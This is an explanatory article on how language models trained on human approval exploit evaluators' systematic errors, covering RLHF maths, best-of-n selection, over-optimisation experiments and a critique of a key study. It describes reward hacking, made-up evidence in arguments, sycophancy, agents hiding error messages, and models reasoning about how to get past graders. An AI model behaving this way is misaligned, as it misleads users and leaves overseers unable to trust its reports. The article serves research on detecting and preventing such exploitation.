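# How stronger AI models can exploit the errors of human evaluators, and how to test for it

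## What it means to exploit a human evaluator

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognise one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, therefore ask people, called evaluators, to judge whether outputs are good or correct, and train the model to produce more of what they approve. Evaluators sometimes approve work that is wrong, and training then rewards it just as it rewards correct work. A model exploits its evaluators when it is rewarded for a wrong output because they failed to notice the error.

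AI developers still rely on human judgement as models improve. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find it at every stage of training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists paid crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". Meanwhile, the capability gap, the difference in skill between the model and whoever checks it, has widened. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run.

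### From ratings to a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early version, in which researchers trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a score to aim for. A contractor watched two clips of the policy, the system being trained, and picked the better one. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and each choice took three to five seconds on average. Even at that speed, people couldn't judge everything the policy did, because training can need thousands of hours of experience. So the researchers fitted a second neural network, the reward model, to people's choices and used the model's predictions as the policy's score. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI,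 2017) describes a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. Those choices took under an hour of an evaluator's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of practice.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same steps to text, with people choosing the best of four responses to a prompt. Developers ask for comparisons because absolute marks are inconsistent from one person to the next. With comparisons, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, only the difference between two scores matters. In the simplest form, the reward model gives each output a number $r$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

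$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp r(A)}{\exp r(A) + \exp r(B)}$

If evaluators prefer A to B three times out of four, the fitted reward model puts $r(A)$ about 1.1 above $r(B)$, whether they preferred A because it was correct or because it was written more confidently. The policy then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers replace the human evaluator with a model judge, a language model that scores outputs. The structure stays mostly the same, but the policy can then exploit the judge's errors instead of the human's.

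### True quality, approval and the training score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is whether the output is good or correct. Measuring it requires ground truth, an answer from a more reliable source than the evaluation being tested, such as several experts with no time limit. This is too expensive for routine training. Approval is an evaluator's judgment under working conditions, often made alone and with limited time. The training score is the automatic number used to train the policy, usually the reward model's prediction of approval.

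RLHF works as hoped only if two assumptions hold. Raters must recognise good performance, so that their approval tracks true quality, and reward models must represent the raters faithfully, so that the training score tracks that approval. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers both assumptions strong, and either can fail while the other holds.

Suppose the policy has to write a short program that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value once the list is sorted. It submits a program that returns the number in the middle position without sorting the list. The reviewer tries 1, 2, 3 and gets 2, then tries 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and gets 30. Both answers are right, so the reviewer approves the program. The full test set has 34 lists, most of them unsorted, and the program fails on nearly all of the ones the reviewer didn't try.

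Those proportions are realistic. Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark that supplied the problems averages 34 tests per problem. For training, the researchers imitated the human reviewer with a scoring rule that gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests. A rule like that gives the same score to four quite different programs for the median exercise.

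| Program | Training score | Approval | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list and returns the middle value | 1 | Approved | Correct |
| Returns the middle position without sorting | 1 | Approved | Wrong |
| Holds stored answers to the two automatic tests and nothing else | 1 | Rejected | Wrong |
| Correct, but so tangled that the reviewer gives up | 1 | Rejected | Correct |

The program that skips the sorting exploits the evaluator, while the program with stored answers exploits only the automatic score, since a quick look at the code or a test on one new list reveals the trick. Both are reward hacking, which means gaining a higher score through faults in the scoring without doing the intended task better. The term also covers, for example, tampering with the software that runs the tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling these mechanisms into one rate. That warning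 matters here because a model that never tampers with a test may still write wrong answers that people believe.

Fooling only the automatic score is the milder fault because, as Wen and colleagues point out, people who recognise the bad output can still reject it. They cite a 2017 summarisation model that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with reference summaries, although its summaries were barely readable. This fault also arises more easily, because the policy is trained directly on the automatic score, while a trick that fools a person has to work on someone whose judgments were never used in training.

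Errors in the reward model and errors in human judgment also need different fixes. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, presumably because people could see the odd behaviour and rate it lower. If people make the mistake themselves, new comparisons would only teach the reward model to reproduce it more accurately.

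In an early example of this harder case, from the same line of work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it appeared on video to be grasping it. OpenAI's researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. This changed the checker, which is the whole judging procedure, including the evaluator and their time, tools and any AI assistance. For example, a reviewer with ten minutes is a different checker from the same reviewer with a full test suite.

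### Random and systematic error

A tired reviewer who clicks the wrong button has made a random error. The error is unrelated to what was on the screen, and other reviewers will mostly not repeat it. If five reviewers each err independently 20% of the time, a majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. With nine reviewers, this drops to about 2%.

A systematic error is a mistake that evaluators make repeatedly on the same kind of input. Reviewers might, for example, tend to type their test numbers in ascending order. Each of them would then approve the median program that never sorts its input, and adding more reviewers to a majority vote would not change the result.

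When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model, they allowed only for random human error. They assumed that the evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted preference from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$ and caps it at 95%, however large the difference in scores. This accounts for occasional slips, but not for a mistake that all evaluators make in the same direction. The fitted model instead assigns a higher reward to whatever caused that mistake.

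A policy can also learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones. A systematic error depends on features of the output, which the policy can learn to produce, whereas a random error is unrelated to the output. Because training searches through many outputs, a systematic error that is rare in ordinary work can become more common.

Psychologists have catalogued many human errors that a model might exploit. AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots, among others. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, add context effects, in which an irrelevant third option shifts people's choice between two others, and anchoring, in which a number already in view skews an estimate. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) gives an example of the effect of wording: people's judgement of how wrong an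 action is can change when the question includes the word "morally". Much of this research predates chatbots, and Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied it to the judging of open-ended text. There is good evidence that such errors exist, but their size in any particular checking task has to be measured.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set up panels of judges that were copies of one model and gave most of the copies the same false belief. Majority voting preserved the error, even with seven judges instead of three. Because the researchers planted the belief, the result doesn't show how often evaluators share errors in practice.

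In training, the errors that matter most are wrong outputs that the checker accepts as right. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs accepted this way. Rejecting a tangled but correct program wastes good work, but if the checker accepts a sorting program that never sorts, training pushes the policy to produce more like it.

### Exploitation without intent

A model can "exploit" or "fool" an evaluator without a plan, though both words suggest one. The robot could have come upon the camera position by chance. Evaluators mistook it for a grasp, so the behaviour scored well and training made it more frequent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the early cases as behaviours that simple systems found more or less by accident and that training reinforced because they scored well. Wen and colleagues,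 who found that ordinary RLHF raised approval more than correctness, call the behaviour "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. Their finding would hold even if the model had no aim of deceiving people.

The same thing has happened in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traces part of the fault to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. This explanation is tentative, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Before launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the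 model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. The user trial, like the thumbs-up signal, measured approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting that users were approving of worse answers.

Some recent cases look deliberate. Rogero collects examples from 2025 and 2026 in which models reason in writing about how to get past a grader, and cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A model that reasons about its grader may well find faults far faster than it would by blind trial and error. But a wrong output that the grader accepts is a false positive whatever the model intended, so testers can count false positives without determining intent.

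### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

More time and more reviewers will not always be enough when the model knows things the reviewers do not. Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. AISI describes the general idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. These methods are still mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

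In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The hope is that each will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would miss alone.

In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions, and the judge decides whether to believe the adviser. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and Carro and colleagues use it to simulate the signal from ordinary RLHF. In many experiments the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, with human participants, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not assign the adviser an answer to defend and has the judge assess one that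 the stronger model itself proposed, so results labelled "consultancy" are not all comparable.

Both arrangements still depend on an evaluator. The judge in a debate can also make systematic errors, and researchers call exploiting these errors judge hacking.

### Deciding whether to rely on a checker

Someone who wants to train or select a stronger model on human approval has a practical decision to make: can they rely on this checker to score this model? The answer belongs to the pair, and to the kind of task. A reviewer who types two ordered lists may do well enough against a policy whose programs crash on any input, and badly against one whose mistakes show up only on unsorted lists. Watching approval climb during training will not settle it, since approval climbs both when the work improves and when the evaluators are missing more. The decision calls for tasks with a known ground truth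 and for somebody who is trying to get wrong answers past the checker. The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Estimate how hard training will search against the checker, and look at what approval-based training has already done to human judgement in experiments.
2. Measure how often evaluators accept wrong outputs while nobody is trying to fool them.
3. Set a weaker adversary, a person or model less capable than the system of eventual concern, to find wrong outputs that the checker accepts.
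4. If the adversary finds few or none, calculate what that implies for a policy that makes thousands or millions of attempts.
5. Ask whether the result still holds for a more capable policy, which may make mistakes of a kind the adversary never produced.
6. Strengthen the checker where it failed, and run the adversary against it again.
7. Choose a training protocol that can tolerate some errors nobody has located.

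## How search turns rare mistakes into common ones

A checker that accepts one in a hundred wrong answers is good enough for marking ordinary work. Training and selection are more demanding because they draw many outputs from the policy and favour the ones that score well. Simple arithmetic shows when a small error rate is harmless and when it ruins the result.

### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

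Suppose every output is either right or wrong, and the checker either accepts or rejects it. The acceptance rate includes some wrong outputs and misses some right ones, so it differs from true accuracy by a fixed sum:

$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{true accuracy} = (\text{share wrong} \times \text{false positive rate}) - (\text{share right} \times \text{false negative rate})$

The false negative rate is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects.

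Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and a checker has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%. The checker accepts 62% of outputs, which is close to the policy's accuracy only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If training then changes only the wrong answers, so that the checker accepts half of them, acceptance rises to 74% while accuracy stays at 60%. If the false positive rate had stayed at 20%, 74% acceptance would have meant 77% accuracy. Someone who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell whether accuracy improved.

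So the checker's false positive rate depends on which wrong outputs the policy produces, and search changes which ones it produces.

### Keeping the best of a hundred

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n selection, which samples n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. Developers use it to improve answers and to pick examples for further training.

Suppose that 0.1% of the policy's answers to a hard question are correct, 1% are wrong but convincing enough for the checker to accept, and the rest are visibly wrong. The checker accepts a given sample with probability 1.1%, so the chance that it accepts none of a hundred samples is $0.989^{100}$, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, it accepts at least one. There are ten convincing wrong answers for every correct one, so if the selector picks at random among the accepted answers, ten in eleven of its picks are wrong.

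| Samples drawn | Checker accepts something | Final answer is right | Final answer is wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 67% | 6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 9% | 91% |

More sampling does not make the mix of accepted answers any worse. It is ten to one from the start. With one sample, though, the checker nearly always rejects, and the bad mix hardly ever reaches anyone. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If $a$ is the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that the checker accepts it at all, then the final answer is correct with probability

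$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$

As sampling continues, the bracketed term approaches 1, so the success rate approaches $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Here that share is one in eleven, and more sampling cannot raise the success rate above it.

On an easy question, 60% of answers might be correct, 1% wrong but convincing, and 39% visibly wrong. A hundred samples will almost certainly include an answer the checker accepts, and only one accepted answer in 61 is wrong, which is under 2%. Yet the checker's false positive rate is higher than on the hard question, since it accepts one wrong answer in 40 rather than about one in 100. Search favors exploitation when correct answers are rare, so a false positive rate means little without the policy's real success rate on the same kind of task. This is a problem because the tasks for which people most want a stronger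 model are mostly ones where current models seldom succeed.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on mathematics problems. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one, then had human experts re-mark a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found that 28% of these solutions were wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where the model needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Two model judges that re-marked the same kind of sample found far fewer errors, 24% and 13% in the hardest group. The researchers also trained a Llama model on examples selected this way. Raising the number of samples per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training pairs, but the trained model's average benchmark score fell from 21.7 to 20.7.

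Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make some of the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight model judges. Wrong solutions can also pass unit tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that sampling until a solution passes relies on a verifier that rejects every wrong solution, and that coding and reasoning tasks rarely have one.

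Assuming a random choice among the accepted answers is fairly optimistic. Many systems pick the highest-scoring answer instead, so the result depends on which answers score highest. Suppose the convincing wrong answers on the hard question always score a little higher than the correct ones. The system then picks a correct answer only if the samples include no convincing wrong ones. The chance of this rises to about 3.5% at around 95 samples, then falls to less than 0.01% at a thousand. If the correct answers score higher, more sampling keeps helping, even though the false positive rate is the same in both cases.

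### Reinforcement learning and the price of drift

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the policy. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, hoping to keep the policy where its scores are reliable. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs. Training maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

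The problem has an exact solution, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets as updating a prior belief on evidence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of output $y$ and $r(y)$ its score, the best policy is

$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the quantity to maximise equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term is a constant, and the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

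The odds between two outputs therefore change by a factor of $\exp(\text{score difference}/\beta)$. Say the starting model shows some behaviour 0.01% of the time, and the behaviour scores 0.2 higher than everything else because evaluators misjudge it. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The behaviour's weight rises from 0.0001 to 2.2, against about 1 for everything else, so it ends up in 69% of outputs. The penalty is working as designed. The new policy gains 0.138 in average score, which is more than the 0.114 penalty for its drift, so the training objective favours the change.

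The outcome depends heavily on the penalty. At 0.04 the same behaviour reaches only 1.5%, and at 0.01 it appears in almost all outputs. Rarity gives little protection, because a behaviour ten times rarer, at 0.001%, would still reach 18% with a penalty of 0.02. A tester who looked at 300 outputs of the starting model would have about a 3% chance of seeing the 0.01% behaviour.

The formula also implies that training doesn't change the odds of two outputs relative to each other if they have the same score. On the hard question above, a checker that can only accept or reject gives the correct answers and the convincing wrong ones equal scores, so ideal training also produces ten wrong answers for every right one. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) treats this as a baseline and examines how real training departs from it. Real training adjusts one set of parameters that all prompts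 share, so what the checker accepts on one prompt affects the answers to others.

In one experiment, a very small language model was trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer plus one designated wrong answer per problem. The false positive rate was the same in every run, but the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut this to 2.5%, because all the other problems penalised it. When one wrong answer worked on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. At the next larger learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The setting is tiny, but it gives a reason to worry more about systematic errors than scattered ones. For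 example, reviewers who always type their test numbers in ascending order will accept code that skips sorting in every exercise that needs it, so training rewards that shortcut across many exercises. The number of errors a fix removes is also a poor guide to how much it helps. Two fixes to Li and colleagues' verifier that removed equally many errors gave results up to 38 points apart in true accuracy.

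Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't tell from the training record alone whether this is happening. If two cases differ only in which of the accepted answers are truly correct, the verifier gives the same verdicts in both. Training then runs identically, and a monitor that reads only the scores, samples and gradients can't distinguish them. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 40%, correct answers fall from 54% to 48% of the total, but the record would not reveal this decline. Only information about correctness from outside the verifier can reveal it. When Moya and colleagues added audits that supply this information to a language model's training, the decline in correctness reversed.

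### Heavy and light tails

So far the scoring error has had a fixed size, but reward models score on an open-ended scale and may give some outputs absurdly high scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper treats the score as true quality plus an error. The error is light-tailed if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as with the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

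When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a high average score while changing very little. It behaves as before nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose the new policy produces errors above some size $t$ with frequency $1/t$. This adds about a point or more to its average score, whatever $t$ is. The resulting KL divergence from the old policy depends on how rare such errors were before. In the table, the heavy-tailed error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and the light-tailed error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

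| Size of error, $t$ | New frequency | Drift, heavy tail | Drift, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 500 |

For comparison, best-of-100 selection amounts to a drift of about 3.6 from the starting model. Exploiting more extreme errors takes more and more drift if the errors have a light tail, but if the tail is heavy, the drift required shrinks toward zero. A penalty on drift therefore cannot rule out policies that exploit heavy-tailed errors, and the true quality of those policies may be no better than the starting model's.

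Best-of-n has this problem too. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast the largest of n errors grows. For normally distributed errors, it grows like the square root of $\log n$, so going from 100 samples to 10,000 multiplies it by about 1.4. For one of their heavy-tailed families, it grows like $(\log n)^2$, and the same increase in samples multiplies it by 4. They propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalizes making very rare outputs common. In their experiments, it limited extreme scores better.

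To see how likely this is in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on random text. A deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found only modest scores, on extremely improbable strings. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only two fairly small models. The problem also disappears if the score is bounded, as it is when an evaluator can only say yes or no.

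Light tails alone do not guarantee good results. The theorem for light-tailed errors also assumes that the error is independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. In their counterexample, the scorer makes errors only on outputs of middling quality. If those errors vary more than quality does, a search for very high scores returns almost nothing but overrated middling work. The average true quality of the selection then falls back to that of the unselected outputs, even though neither error nor quality has a heavy tail. Human errors could easily follow this pattern, since a wrong answer that looks competent is easier to overrate than gibberish.

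### What experiments on over-optimisation found

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and called its score the gold score. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3-type policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

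The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score under optimisation kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty did no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so an amount of divergence that is safe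 for one method cannot be assumed safe for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that train directly on preferences, so dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. To double the KL divergence that the data can support, a developer must roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

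The effect of the policy's own size is less clear, and bigger models do not always exploit more. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found nearly the same over-optimisation in both. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the comparison to 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak model as verifier. The larger policies did better work, but the share of newly credited points that a stronger panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three. In coding, *SpecBench* (2026) finds less reward hacking in more capable models, although all of them scored almost the same on the tests they could optimise for. It also finds more reward hacking in longer programs, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Both *SpecBench* results fit the arithmetic of the hard question, since a stronger model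 succeeds honestly more often on a given task, and all models do so less often on longer tasks. The results offer limited reassurance, because developers rarely keep giving a stronger model the same tasks.

None of the gold-standard experiments can show what happens when the labeller is wrong, because the gold model is right by definition. They measure only how badly a reward model imitates its labeller. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the robot that only seemed to grasp its object as an example of what their set-up misses.

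### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

That robot fooled people because they saw it from only one camera angle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case. The policy sees the whole world it acts in, while the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file, and guesses the rest. The evaluator prefers whichever course of events has the higher expected value given that guess. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who has sound values and chooses sensibly given their beliefs. Even so, ordinary RLHF learns how good things look to the evaluator, and the policy maximises that.

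In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the second installation may fail. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an evaluator who finds nothing in the log about the second installation cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. As an illustration, suppose a reported failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. An evaluator who thinks hiding and skipping are equally likely values the silent log at −3, which is better than the −5 for an honest error message, so training favours hiding. Honesty would score better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that the assistant had hidden a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this example, the agents switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the theory predicted.

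Lang and colleagues prove in their main theorem that this is one of two ways to go wrong. Overestimation is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the policy, and underestimation is the average amount by which they underrate it. Apparent value minus true value is then overestimation minus underestimation. For outputs that are either right or wrong, this is the acceptance identity, with false positives as overestimation and false negatives as underestimation. If the policy that looks best differs from the one that is truly best, it has higher apparent value and lower true value, so the gap between the two values is larger. Either overestimation went up, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimation went down at the expense of true value, which they call overjustification. For example, an assistant overjustifies when it fills the log with unwanted details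 so that nobody can doubt it did the work. The proof needs no assumption about the model's intentions, and it also covers direct training on preferences.

More data cannot help here, because the comparisons are already unlimited, and neither can a larger panel that reads the same log. Lang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator sees and believes. In three of four small simulations, this produced the truly best policy where ordinary RLHF had not. In the fourth, a version of the installation problem, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages beforehand, so the algorithm could not learn from any number of human choices that people value the two cases differently.

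## Has training on approval made models better at misleading people?

In theory, a model trained on approval will produce more of the errors its evaluators miss. Few researchers have tested this on people. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. A re-examination at ICLR 2026 found serious faults in part of it. The evidence about ratings from ordinary users comes from simulations and one well-documented failure in ChatGPT.

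### An experiment with paid evaluators

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. The reading task used questions from QuALITY about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already settled the right answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones, and the model picked one and wrote an argument for it. The programming task used algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem.

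The researchers ran the reading task twice, with different reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 judgements of answers and arguments that people had made, without a time limit, in an earlier experiment on debate. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers used the rule that rewards a program for passing the two simplest tests. That rule agreed with the human evaluators (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (0.63). The policies were small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming.

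The researchers screened the evaluators. For the reading task, they hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 of them after a trial of ten practice items. Those they dropped included people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they started with 20 students experienced in Python and kept 10. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions from before and after training. They didn't know which version had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

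Evaluators earned larger bonuses for correct judgements. In the reading task, a correct judgement earned \$3 and an incorrect one \$1.50. In programming, a verdict given with full confidence earned \$9 if right and \$1 if wrong, while one given with 75% confidence earned \$4 if right and \$2 if wrong. Full confidence therefore paid better on average whenever the evaluator had more than a one-in-six chance of being right, so the stated confidence levels mean little, and Wen and colleagues advise caution in reading them. But accepting a program paid no better than rejecting it, so the bonuses gave evaluators no reason to approve bad work.

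| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the reading task, approval rose by less than the false positive rate because that rate covers only wrong outputs. A policy that is close to guessing gets about half of two-answer questions wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false positive rate adds only about 12 points to overall approval. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. This makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise the rate could have risen just because the trained policy's errors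 fell on harder questions, but it means the two rows describe slightly different samples.

The evaluators on the reading task were weak checkers from the start. Before the model was trained on approval, they were already wrong more than 40% of the time, and random guessing between two answers would give an error rate of 50%. An ordinary adult needs about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so in three minutes they could read perhaps a fifth of the passage. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their error rate rose above 50%.

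The error rate rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the change. The programming result is only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.049), which is unsurprising with ten people. The evaluators did not reduce their effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

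In the most informative control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on actual correctness instead of the flawed reward, and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the approval-based rewards. The extra false positives therefore came from what the approval-based rewards favoured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

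Evaluators' written explanations give some idea of what they missed. On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the untrained version often made up irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version consistently defended one answer with plausible quotations and statistics. In programming, the trained version wrote tangled code with fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

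Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the model's incorrect programs from its internal activity. Their detector did little better than chance, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The stories the model never read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the code from the reading experiment, intending to build on it. They reproduced the published pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. But their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, and the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

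The cause was that the code cut off each story after 482 tokens, roughly the first tenth, before showing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story.

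A policy in that position can seldom work out the answer, and its grader can never check one, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the argument sounds. Search favours exploitation when honest success is scarce, and this is an extreme case. Honest success was scarce here because of the code rather than the difficulty of the questions.

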